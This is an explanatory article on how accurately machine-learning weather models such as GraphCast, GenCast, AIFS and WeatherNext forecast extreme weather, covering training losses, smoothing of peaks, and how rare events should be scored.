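# How reliable machine-learning weather models are in extreme events

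## What are machine-learning weather models, and how good are they on average?

A machine-learning weather model is a neural network, trained on past weather, that computes the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Repeating the calculation gives a global forecast for the next ten to fifteen days. Until about 2022, the leading weather centres made such forecasts only with physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid, a method also called numerical weather prediction. Machine-learning models have since become more accurate than physics-based ones on most average measures. They also need far less computing power. A single processor can produce a forecast in about a minute, while a physics-based model takes most of an hour on part of a supercomputer.

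Average accuracy mostly reflects ordinary weather, but forecasts matter most to people in heatwaves, storms and floods. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies that compared machine-learning and numerical models in extreme conditions. It reports broad agreement that machine-learning models score better overall, but much less agreement about extremes. The disagreement comes partly from how the models work and partly from how researchers score them.

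### How a physics-based forecast is made

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model that most meteorologists regard as the best in the world. "Medium-range" means from about one day to two weeks ahead.

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and weather stations provide millions of measurements a day, but these leave gaps and some are wrong. ECMWF starts with its own most recent short-range forecast, the "background", and corrects it. It compares each measurement with the background value for the same place and time (Dahoui, English and colleagues, *Behind every forecast*, 2026). An unusual difference can point to a failing instrument.

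Data assimilation then combines the background with the measurements that pass these checks. For example, suppose the background gives a temperature of 20 °C at some spot, a thermometer there reads 23 °C, and the thermometer's average squared error is half that of the background. The best combined estimate gives the thermometer twice the weight: (20 + 2 × 23) / 3 = 22 °C. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), solves this kind of problem for the whole globe at once, over a window of several hours instead of a single moment. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the result as an "analysis", which serves as the starting state of the next forecast.

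The computer steps the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics forward in time from that starting state. The IFS works on a grid with points about 9 km apart and uses approximate formulas for smaller processes, including many in clouds. According to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for comparing machine-learning and physics-based models, one 15-day run takes about 52 minutes on 64 supercomputer nodes with 128 processor cores each. Because data assimilation also takes time, users receive a forecast about six to seven hours after its nominal start.

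ECMWF long ran the IFS in two forms, and both appear in almost every study of machine-learning models. HRES was a single high-resolution forecast from the best available starting state. The IFS ensemble is a set of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. ECMWF runs an ensemble because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow and after some days several quite different outcomes are possible. If 10 of the 50 forecasts bring a storm to a certain coast, a forecaster can put the chance at roughly 20%, which a single forecast can't provide. Researchers still use the name HRES, although ECMWF made HRES identical to the ensemble's unperturbed "control" forecast in November 2024 and retired the label with the IFS upgrade of May 2026.

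The same machinery produced the data that the machine-learning models depend on. To make ERA5, its reconstruction of past global weather, ECMWF used its 2016 version of the IFS to assimilate observations from earlier decades. The result is an hourly record of the whole atmosphere back to 1940, on a grid of about 30 km. Unlike raw measurements, ERA5 is complete and consistent, but it is still the output of a model, and Rasp and colleagues warn that its rainfall sometimes differs greatly from rain-gauge measurements. ECMWF is now producing a successor, ERA6, and expects the first data at the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

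### How a neural network replaces the equations

Most machine-learning weather models leave data assimilation as it is and take over only the second step. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the calculation in essentially this form:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f( x(t), x(t − Δt), … )

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, meaning the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every grid point, at a dozen or more heights. The neural network is f, and Δt is the time step, usually 6 to 24 hours. The network takes in the current state, often with the one before it, and outputs the change over the next step. Adding that change to the current state gives the new state.

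To look further ahead, the program feeds the new state back in as input, a process called step-by-step rollout. With a 6-hour step, 40 passes make a ten-day forecast. The time between the start of the forecast and the moment it describes is the lead time. An error made in the first pass enters every later one, so developers often train the network on several steps in a row, which makes it less likely to drift into states unlike any real weather.

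Developers train the network by giving it a past state from ERA5, comparing its output with the ERA5 state one step later, and adjusting the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. Developers of a pure machine-learning model don't build in the equations of motion or the conservation of energy, so the model can only learn such regularities from the examples. The 39 years from 1979 to 2017, a common training period, contain about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals, but very few examples of any one kind of disaster.

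The table compares three well-known early models with HRES, using figures that Rasp and colleagues collected in 2023. A GPU is a graphics processor, and a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks. A grid spacing of 0.25° is a little under 30 km at the equator.

| Model | Developer | Grid spacing | Training data | Training effort | Time for one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 0.25° | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 16 days on 192 GPUs | several seconds on one GPU |
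| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 0.25° | ERA5, 1979–2019 | 4 weeks on 32 TPUs | about 1 minute on one TPU |
| FuXi | Fudan University | 0.25° | ERA5, 1979–2017 | about 8 days on 8 GPUs | — |
| HRES | ECMWF | 0.1° | none | none | about 50 minutes on 64 nodes |

The models differ in architecture. Pangu-Weather uses a transformer, the design behind language models, while GraphCast uses a network that passes information along the edges of a mesh laid over the globe. Beucler and colleagues cite recent design studies suggesting that no single architecture accounts for the models' accuracy, provided the network is large enough and the training well tuned.

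Machine-learning models still depend on physics-based models, which, as Beucler and colleagues point out, supply their training data and, for most of them, their starting states. For example, when ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, including its treatment of snow on sea ice, it changed the starting states that its own machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), receives. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had retrained the single-forecast version with five months of data from the upgraded system, but its errors for Arctic air temperature near the ground still rose by as much as 30% when measured against the new analyses. The increase was less evident when they measured the errors against actual observations.

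Developers are trying to make these models less dependent on the analysis, the estimate of the current state of the atmosphere from which forecasts usually start. ECMWF now runs a prototype, AI-DOP, that steps through the latest 30 hours of observations and forecasts directly from them, without an analysis. WeatherNext 3, which Google released in September 2026, still starts from an analysis but adds hourly satellite images that are at least five hours more recent than the analysis.

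### One forecast or many

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic models, which produce one forecast from each starting state. Developers usually train such models to minimize the average squared error or a similar measure. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average of all possible outcomes given today's weather, and this averaging tends to flatten peaks.

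Probabilistic models produce many forecasts, each meant as a plausible future. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, does this by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and refines it over repeated passes into a possible next state of the atmosphere. Google's 2025 model WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS, are faster because they feed random numbers into the network itself and need only one pass per time step. Each new set of random numbers produces a new forecast, so a weather service can generate as many as it wants. According to ECMWF, AIFS ENS trains with only two forecasts at a time but runs with 50 plus a control forecast. WeatherNext 2 combines four separately trained copies of the network, so the spread of its forecasts also reflects uncertainty about the network itself.

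Training on squared error would push all these forecasts towards the same average, so the developers of WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS instead used variants of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). CRPS compares the whole distribution of forecasts with what happened, and lower values are better.

Most published tests on extremes used deterministic models, but the leading systems of late 2026 are probabilistic, so the results may not apply to them.

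### The average scores

For a single forecast the usual measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( average of (forecast − truth)² )

The average covers all grid points, usually weighted by area, and all days of the test period, often a full year. Researchers compute it separately for each variable, height and lead time. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 such combinations, and GenCast later beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320, using probabilistic measures. Messori and colleagues quote both results as typical of the headline scores that established the field's reputation. These percentages count wins regardless of size, so a lead of 0.5% counts as much as a lead of 15%.

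The scores also depend on the verification reference, the dataset used as the truth because no one has a perfect record of the atmosphere. Two options are ERA5 and HRES-fc0, the state from which HRES starts. Messori and colleagues note that ERA5 can favour machine-learning models, which were trained to reproduce it, and that the operational analysis can favour HRES. In the 2023 benchmark, Rasp and colleagues scored machine-learning models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, because HRES measured against ERA5 would already have an error at hour zero.

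The starting states raised a similar problem in early tests. For forecasts that start at midnight or noon Greenwich time, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours after the start, while an operational analysis uses observations from only up to three hours after. To estimate how much the later observations helped, GraphCast's developers compared forecasts that started at different times of day and found differences in RMSE of up to 5%. An advantage of that size could explain narrow wins but hardly the whole pattern, and the machine-learning models' lead has since held up in daily operation.

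When ECMWF upgraded its systems on 12 May 2026, it stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models alongside its own AIFS. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5–15% below those of the IFS for most variables, both near the surface and higher up. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. AIFS achieves this on a coarser grid than the IFS, 31 km against 9 km. However, ECMWF found that the first version of AIFS ENS did worse than the IFS ensemble high in the atmosphere, for example on temperature at the 100 hPa pressure level, roughly 16 km up. AIFS also tends to make tropical cyclones too weak, although it places them more accurately than the IFS does.

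Google's models have a larger lead, at least on temperature. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, none of whom work for a developer of these models, compared them with the IFS ensemble on air temperature 2 metres above the ground, over all land areas in 2022. Three days ahead, the CRPS of WeatherNext 2 was 25% lower than that of the IFS ensemble, and the CRPS of GenCast was 17% lower. A standard statistical correction, of the kind that most weather services apply before they issue a forecast, lowered the CRPS of the IFS ensemble by 14%. This fairly simple adjustment therefore closes more than half of the gap between WeatherNext 2 and the raw physics-based forecasts. Against the corrected ensemble, which is the fairer comparison, the lead of WeatherNext 2 is about 13%.

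The strongest system with detailed published results in late 2026 is WeatherNext 3. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that its CRPS for the upper atmosphere is about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's, taking HRES-fc0 as the truth, so its forecasts stay equally accurate for about six hours longer. Physics-based forecasting gained roughly one day of lead time per decade. At that rate, a six-hour gain would take two and a half years, but WeatherNext 3 came only a little more than a year after WeatherNext 2.

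The same team compared WeatherNext 3 with the second version of AIFS ENS on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026, with new forecasts twice a day. WeatherNext 3's scores for the upper atmosphere were about 10% better on average over the first forecast week. Six weeks of one northern summer is a small sample, and each system was scored against its own starting state, but WeatherNext 3 led on all the upper-level variables. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) also cites live evaluations by an outside company, Brightband, that rank WeatherNext 3 first. WindBorne, a rival company, had claimed first place for its own WeatherMesh-6 in June. The ranking may well change again, since ECMWF (2026) had tentatively scheduled a third version of AIFS for the last quarter of the year.

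Some of the most persuasive results for WeatherNext 3 come from weather stations, because their measurements don't depend on any model. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues kept 5% of their land stations out of training and tested the model on the airport stations among them. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than the IFS ensemble's. Part of the gain comes from predicting temperature on a 5 km grid and accounting for the height of the ground, which helps most in hills and along coasts.

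For rain, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the data used to check the forecasts. At short lead times it reached 60% against a satellite-based rainfall product, 30% against a mainly radar-based product for the United States, and 10% against rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 had trained on the same satellite product, so the lower figures are the safer guide. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues scored rainfall only up to a threshold of 4 mm in six hours, a moderate amount, because heavier falls were too rare in their data for a reliable score. They left extreme rain to future work. The lead of the best machine-learning models is well established for average weather, but the paper that introduced the newest of them gives no score for the rain that causes floods.

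### Three grades of extreme

Different kinds of extreme events pose different problems for a model trained on past weather. Messori and colleagues separate extremes that occur in the training data from those more extreme than anything in it. It helps here to divide the second group in two, which makes three grades.

The mildest grade of extreme weather is rare but present in the training data. A typical definition is a temperature above the 99th percentile for its place and time of year. Four decades of ERA5 contain many such cases at every location. They are only a small share of the training data, so a network trained on them may still predict these extremes badly, but it does not have to extrapolate beyond the data.

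A record-breaking event exceeds the most extreme value in a stated historical period at that place and time of year. Wessel and colleagues count a temperature as a record if it is higher than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour. A model may still have trained on similar values from elsewhere. When temperatures in England first passed 40 °C, in July 2022, ERA5 already contained many hotter days in Spain, Iraq and Australia, and a network might in principle apply what it learned from them to England. The event itself may also be in the training data. A heatwave in 2020 can be a record against 1979–2017, for example, yet the training data of AIFS ENS include ERA5 up to 2022. Because the world is warming, records fall more often than they would in a stable climate, so a model in daily use will regularly have to forecast them.

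The most severe grade is the gray swan, an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the historical or training record. An example would be a hurricane more intense than any observed in any ocean. A machine-learning model has to extrapolate to such an event because it has no similar one from another region to learn from. Physics-based models also have faults in these cases, including coarse grids and approximate cloud formulas, but the equations they solve do not depend on how strong past storms were.

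### What an average can hide

Headline scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test, and some simple arithmetic shows how little the rarest cases count in them. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's temperature forecasts concern records. On these its RMSE is 2 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), and on all the others it is 1.5 K. The total is

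√(0.999 × 1.5² + 0.001 × 2²) = 1.501 K.

Now let the error on records double to 4 K while everything else stays the same:

√(0.999 × 1.5² + 0.001 × 4²) = 1.505 K.

The total rises by less than 0.3%, even though squaring gives large errors extra weight. For it to rise by 10%, the error on records would have to reach about 22 K, which would be obvious without a score.

In practice, a new model changes ordinary and extreme forecasts at the same time, which makes changes in the extremes even harder to see in the average. Suppose a replacement cuts the ordinary error by 10%, to 1.35 K, but doubles the error on records to 4 K. Its total RMSE is 1.355 K, which is 9.7% better than the original and well within the range that separates AIFS from the IFS. A reader who saw only the averages could not tell this replacement from one that improved everywhere. Halving the original model's error on records,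 from 2 K to 1 K, would lower total RMSE only from 1.501 K to 1.500 K.

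## Why does training for low average error flatten extremes?

An average score can hide a model's errors on extremes. Training on an average error also causes such errors, because a deterministic network that perfectly minimises its squared error will still forecast weaker peaks than occur in real weather.

### The best single forecast is an average

Let Y be the wind speed that occurs, a the forecast, and μ the average of all the values that Y could take given today's weather, each weighted by its probability. E stands for an average of this kind. Writing Y − a as (Y − μ) + (μ − a) and squaring gives

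E[(Y − a)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + 2(μ − a) E[Y − μ] + (μ − a)²

= E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − a)²

The middle term vanishes because Y − μ is zero on average. The forecast a then appears only in the last term, which is smallest when a = μ. So the expected squared error is lowest when the model predicts μ, the conditional mean.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a storm arrives tomorrow, and the wind will be 30 m/s if it does and 10 m/s otherwise. The conditional mean is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 m/s.

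| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 120 | 6 |
| 16 m/s | 84 | 8.4 |
| 30 m/s | 280 | 14 |

The forecast with the lowest squared error is a wind speed that will not occur. A port that stops its cranes at 25 m/s would keep them running on a forecast of 16 m/s, even though the wind has a 30% chance of exceeding the port's limit.

Training on absolute error doesn't solve the problem. Beucler and colleagues explain that absolute error is lowest at the conditional median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. In this example the median is 10 m/s, so the forecast leaves out the storm. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on absolute error (Bonavita, 2023, *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*).

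Averaging also weakens wind forecasts because models usually predict wind as two components, west–east and south–north. If a storm centre is equally likely to pass just north or just south of a town, bringing a 20 m/s wind from the west or from the east, the two possible west–east components average to zero. The model then forecasts calm, although a gale is certain. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that GraphCast's wind speeds were far too low on average for this reason. GenCast's were nearly unbiased because each of its forecasts is one possible outcome, so the wind speed can be computed before averaging.

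16 m/s is the right forecast for someone whose losses grow with the squared error. Beucler and colleagues also note that smoothing helps keep long forecasts stable. Smoothing becomes a problem when a user treats the average as a description of tomorrow's actual weather.

### The double penalty

The same thing happens across space. For example, a storm might add 20 m/s to the wind in only the middle cell of a row of five grid cells.

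| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | — |
| Forecast: storm one cell off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 800 |
| Forecast: no storm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The forecast with the right storm in nearly the right place scores twice as badly as the forecast with no storm. It is penalized 400 points for missing the storm in cell 3 and another 400 for predicting one in cell 4. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

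Now suppose the storm is equally likely to hit cell 2, 3 or 4. Forecasting a full-strength storm in cell 3 gives an expected error of 533, and forecasting no storm gives 400. Spreading the storm out, with 6.7 m/s in each of the three cells, reduces the error to 267, but the forecast peak is only a third as high as the real one. For rain, the result is too much drizzle and too little extreme rainfall, which Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) set out to correct in *Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts*.

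Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a general formula for how much smoothing pays. Choose units in which the real weather varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the forecasts and ρ their correlation with the real weather. The expected squared error is then

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

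which is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast that varies as strongly as the real weather has an expected error of 1, no better than forecasting the long-term average every day. Halving the size of the variations lowers the error to 0.75. The less predictable a feature is, the more a model gains by weakening it.

*On the effective resolution of AI weather models* (Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) shows that smoother forecasts get better squared-error scores, especially at long lead times, so headline scores can favor a model partly for its smoothness. The paper proposes making the physics-based forecast as smooth as the AI forecast before comparing them. GraphCast's developers had already made a similar check with optimally blurred forecasts and concluded that smoothing did not account for all of their model's lead. Smoothing is less of a concern for the CRPS results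 of newer probabilistic models, because blurring every forecast in an ensemble does not generally improve its CRPS.

### How smoothing appears in an energy spectrum

Researchers measure smoothing with an energy spectrum. They split a global map, such as a map of wind, into waves of different lengths and plot how much energy, or variation, each length contributes. The wavenumber is the number of waves that fit around the globe, so wavenumber 40 corresponds to a wavelength of about 1,000 km. A blurred forecast has roughly the right energy at long wavelengths and too little at short ones.

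Bonavita, who works at ECMWF, made one of the first detailed analyses of this kind, using Pangu-Weather forecasts from October 2018 to March 2019. Within a day, the forecasts had lost energy at wavelengths shorter than about 500 to 700 km, although the model's grid points are less than 30 km apart. The spectra of the IFS barely changed with lead time. Bonavita also compared five-and-a-half-day forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri, which struck the Philippines and China in July 2023. Observers put its central pressure at 944 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger typhoon. Both forecasts were too weak, but the IFS came closer with 957 hPa, while Pangu-Weather forecast a shallow low of 986 hPa.

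A model's effective resolution is the scale below which it no longer produces realistic variation. Subich and colleagues set this limit for GraphCast at the wavelength where it has lost a quarter of the energy. In five-day forecasts, that wavelength was 1,250 km, more than 40 times the grid spacing. A hurricane is much smaller than that, but its track depends mainly on winds over thousands of kilometres, which smoothing hardly affects. This helps to explain why the same model can predict a hurricane's position well and still make it too weak.

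*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten models and finds that most of those trained on squared error lose 5–15% of their global kinetic energy over 15 days. Large weather systems hold most of that energy, so the loss at the scale of a storm's core could be severe even when the total falls only slightly.

A spectrum measures how much detail a forecast contains, but not whether that detail is real. In tests reported in *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lost small-scale energy over ten days, but FuXi gained some, possibly because of artificial noise between neighbouring grid points. This extra energy does not make FuXi more reliable for predicting extremes.

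### Why forecasts get smoother with lead time

Small features become unpredictable first. A day ahead, the position of a front may be nearly certain, but the position of a single thunderstorm is not. A week ahead, even the front could be in many places, and averaging over those positions removes it.

The amount of smoothing depends on how developers train the model. Selz, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*, find that an ideal deterministic model approximately follows the mean of the forecast distribution over the lead times that its training covers. Training on several steps in a row therefore lowers errors at long range but increases smoothing. In the benchmark by Rasp and colleagues, most of the machine-learning models lost small-scale variation during the first three days and changed little afterwards, which matches training windows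 of one to three days. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of machine-learning, physics-based and hybrid models, includes a model from the China Meteorological Administration whose training extended to day 10. By that day, its forecasts look like an ensemble average.

Bonavita's results show where this explanation is incomplete. After five days, Pangu-Weather had more energy in large weather systems than the IFS ensemble average, as expected from a model trained on steps of at most 24 hours. But in the first 24 hours, it had much less small-scale energy than the ensemble average, which was still almost as sharp as ERA5. The small-scale weather was still predictable then, so an ideal model would not have smoothed it.

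Subich and colleagues offer a likely reason. When they followed a coarse version of GraphCast through training, it learned to weaken small features before it learned to predict them. Later in training it sharpened them again, but only as far as its predictions had improved. A real network therefore smooths whatever it can't predict, including some features that a better model could predict.

Step-by-step rollout can add to the blur, since each pass starts from the smoothed output of the last. But avoiding long training windows can let noise grow. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) describes models that predict satellite images a few hours ahead, one of which produced growing noise at scales of around 50 km. Multi-step training would have reduced the noise, but the developers decided against it because it would also have blurred the fast-changing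 clouds they wanted to predict.

### Rare examples and coarse data

Smoothing is one reason a model may underestimate extremes. Another, Messori and colleagues note, is that training on average error allows a network to do well overall but badly on cases it has rarely seen. They cite a long-range version of FuXi that gave useful forecasts of Eurasian cold spells three to four weeks ahead but did worse on a circulation pattern with few precedents in the training data.

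Smoothing and scarce data cause different errors. With unlimited data, a model trained on squared error would still forecast 16 m/s in the example above, because the outcome is uncertain. Scarce data can cause errors even when the outcome is nearly certain, as on the first day of a forecast, because the network has never learned how rare weather develops. Smoothing also weakens ordinary fronts and showers in the forecast, while scarce data mainly affects forecasts of unusual situations.

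Giving extreme cases more weight in training increases their influence on what the network learns, but it replaces one misleading single number with another. If the developers count errors on 30 m/s days five times, the best forecast in the example rises from 16 to 23.6 m/s. That speed will not occur either, and the forecasts are now too windy on average.

The training data are a third source of weak peaks. ERA5's grid is too coarse for the strongest winds near the centre of a hurricane, so even a perfect copy of ERA5 would be too weak there. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds much more small-scale energy in HRES-fc0, which comes from a model with a finer grid, than in ERA5. According to *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced Microsoft's model Aurora, global data on a 0.1° grid go back only to 2016. In a test on one severe storm, the 0.1° version of Aurora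 was the only machine-learning model to capture the abrupt rise in maximum wind, which GraphCast and Pangu-Weather missed on their 0.25° grids.

One storm is not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the grid, and a finer grid does not eliminate smoothing. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) presents a model for Switzerland with a 1 km grid, trained on squared error. The model still flattens peaks in rain and mountain winds, where the weather is least predictable.

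### Changing the measure of error

Subich and colleagues asked whether a deterministic model could stay sharp if they changed only the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss function. They first split the squared error by wavelength, using spherical harmonics, the natural wave patterns on a sphere. For each wavelength, let F be the amplitude of the waves in the forecast, T the amplitude in the real weather, and c the coherence, a correlation that measures how well the waves line up. The squared error at that wavelength is

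(F − T)² + 2FT(1 − c)

The first term penalises waves of the wrong strength, and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. But a model can also shrink the second term by making F small, which is the double penalty again. Subich and colleagues replaced FT with the larger of F² and T², so that weakening the forecast no longer reduces the penalty for misplacement. With T = 1 and c = 0.5, the ordinary loss is 1 for a full-strength forecast and 0.75 for a half-strength one. With the new loss, these values become 1 and 1.25, so the full-strength forecast now has the lower loss.

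They then trained an existing version of GraphCast further with the new loss. This took about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They report that its effective resolution on forecasts for 2022 improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the original model has lost a quarter of the energy. The retrained model loses hardly any, so the second is the scale at which it starts to have too much.

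The original GraphCast made tropical cyclones between June and September 2022 too weak, and increasingly so with lead time. The retrained model kept them about as strong as in the HRES starting states, where they are already somewhat weaker than observed. Retraining did not change the errors in position. At weather stations, the new loss made extreme winds more realistic, but both versions produced realistic temperature extremes. Smoothing therefore seems to matter more for wind than for heat, which varies less over short distances.

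A sharp single forecast can still put the storm in the wrong place. By the formula for σ and ρ, its squared error will then be higher than that of a smooth forecast with the same correlation. A model trained with the new loss produces a realistic picture of one possible outcome but does not estimate its probability.

### Many sharp forecasts instead of one average

Probabilistic models avoid the choice between blurred and misplaced storms by producing many forecasts. In the wind example, about 30 forecasts in 100 should show 30 m/s and the rest should show 10 m/s. Each forecast is sharp, and the 16 m/s average appears only if a user averages them.

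Diffusion models such as GenCast produce sharp forecasts even though they are also trained on squared error. The network learns to estimate a possible next state of the atmosphere from a version with noise added. A forecast starts from pure noise, so the first estimate is a blurred average of all the possibilities. The program moves only part of the way towards this estimate and then runs the network again. The noise happens to fit one storm position slightly better than others, and each pass narrows the range of states that remain plausible. By the last pass, there is little uncertainty left to average over. Different starting noise leads to a storm in a different place.

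Price and colleagues illustrate the result with Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts were sharp both 1 day and 15 days ahead, with spectra close to ERA5's. The average of 50 of them was blurry, and so was GraphCast's single forecast. *MAUSAM* (2025), a separate test of global models during the South Asian monsoon, also finds that GenCast's spectra match ERA5's at all scales and lead times, while almost all the other models it covers have too little energy even in short forecasts.

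WeatherNext 2 does without these repeated passes and makes a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, according to Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the paper that describes the model under the name FGN. Its developers trained it on CRPS, with two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each outcome y:

loss = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

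The first part of the loss grows as the forecasts move away from the outcome. The last part lowers the loss when the forecasts differ from each other, so giving the same average twice is no longer the best strategy. In the wind example, two forecasts of 16 m/s have an expected loss of 8.4, and two forecasts of 10 m/s have an expected loss of 6. If the forecasts are instead independent draws, the expected loss is lowest, at 4.2, when each shows 30 m/s with probability 0.3, which is how often the storm occurs. Raising that probability to 0.5 would increase the loss to 5.

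The best evidence that the loss function causes the smoothing comes from ECMWF's AIFS model. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions with largely the same architecture, one trained on squared error and one on a variant of CRPS. The squared-error version lost more and more small-scale energy as the lead time grew, while the CRPS version kept a realistic amount throughout the forecast, with no visible blurring after ten days. Adding physical constraints did not help in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025), where versions of FuXi with and without the constraints lost the same fine detail.

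Further training can also turn a deterministic model into a probabilistic one. Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026), in *Xaurora*, made a small version of Aurora into an ensemble model this way, with only 0.64% more parameters. Hybrid systems instead use a machine-learning forecast to steer the large-scale flow of a physics-based model. In the *WP-MIP* comparison, these systems had far more medium-scale detail than the machine-learning forecasts that guided them.

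Probabilistic models are more prone to the opposite fault, which is false fine detail. Lang and colleagues found that an early version of their model built up false small-scale energy, which made the contours on its pressure maps wiggly. The network added each predicted change to the previous state, so small errors stayed behind when a weather system moved on. The developers mostly solved this by removing fine detail from the previous state before adding the change.

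WeatherNext 2 faces a related risk, because its loss scores each location separately without measuring whether neighbouring values fit together. The model therefore takes the same 32 random numbers as input across the whole globe, so that a new draw changes the weather pattern as a whole instead of adding independent errors at each location. AIFS ENS uses separate noise at each location. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) suggests that such noise may explain the unrealistic small-scale energy it finds in GenCast and AIFS ENS.

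Shared noise has not removed the problem entirely. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* finds that WeatherNext 2's forecasts around tropical cyclones in 2025 have more small-scale energy than HRES-fc0 in both pressure and wind. For pressure, the excess grows with lead time.

### What smoothing does not explain

If a model underestimates a record storm, smoothing may be the whole reason, or the model may be unable to predict anything so strong. A single forecast can't show which. The model in the earlier example correctly gives a 30% chance of 30 m/s and forecasts 16 m/s. Suppose a second model gives no chance to winds above 22 m/s and equal chances to 22 and 10 m/s. Its conditional mean is also 16 m/s. If the wind reaches 30 m/s, both forecasts are 14 m/s too low, but only the second model has failed to extrapolate.

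In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to studies of record-breaking weather. Even a perfect forecast of the conditional mean will fall short of the events that turned out most extreme, and the shortfall can grow as researchers select more extreme events. Wessel and colleagues add that HRES is a single physical simulation, not an average, so comparing it with a deterministic machine-learning model mixes differences in forecast type with differences in forecast quality.

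Sharpness doesn't distinguish the two models either. If developers retrained the second model to produce many forecasts, each could be perfectly sharp and still never exceed 22 m/s. Subich and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their sharper GraphCast behaves better outside the conditions it was trained on. Distinguishing the two models requires checking the probabilities they give to winds of 30 m/s, both on days when such winds occur and on days when they don't.

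## How should a forecast of a rare event be scored?

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) showed that measuring forecast errors only on the days that turned out extreme can discredit skilful forecasts. This method also rewards forecasters who exaggerate, because it leaves out the days on which they raised a false alarm.

### Choosing days by their outcome

Suppose the best possible forecast for a certain kind of summer day is 30 °C, and the actual temperatures follow a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 2 °C. About 2.3% of such days exceed 34 °C. Their average temperature is 34.75 °C, so the forecast is on average 4.75 °C too low on those days. Only 0.13% of days exceed 36 °C, and on those it is on average 6.57 °C too low. The error is larger only because the higher threshold excludes the milder days, since the forecast is the same in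 both cases.

In general, if μ is the conditional mean and u the threshold, the average shortfall is

E[Y | Y > u] − μ

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this underprediction is positive whenever the outcome could fall on either side of the threshold u, and that it never shrinks as u rises. Underprediction that grows with an event's severity therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is faulty.

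A second hypothetical forecaster always predicts 34.75 °C. On days above 34 °C, this forecaster has an RMSE of 0.7 °C, compared with 4.8 °C for the perfect forecast. Over all days, the constant forecast has an RMSE of 5.2 °C and the perfect forecast 2 °C. Someone who scored only the hot days would therefore choose the second forecaster, whose predictions are usually almost 5 °C too high.

The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the weather was. If the forecast is 34 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the days that pass 34 °C will be on average 1.6 °C warmer than forecast. With a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, typical of a much shorter lead time, they will be only 0.4 °C warmer. So if a model falls several degrees short of a record one day ahead, the selection of hot days can't explain most of its error.

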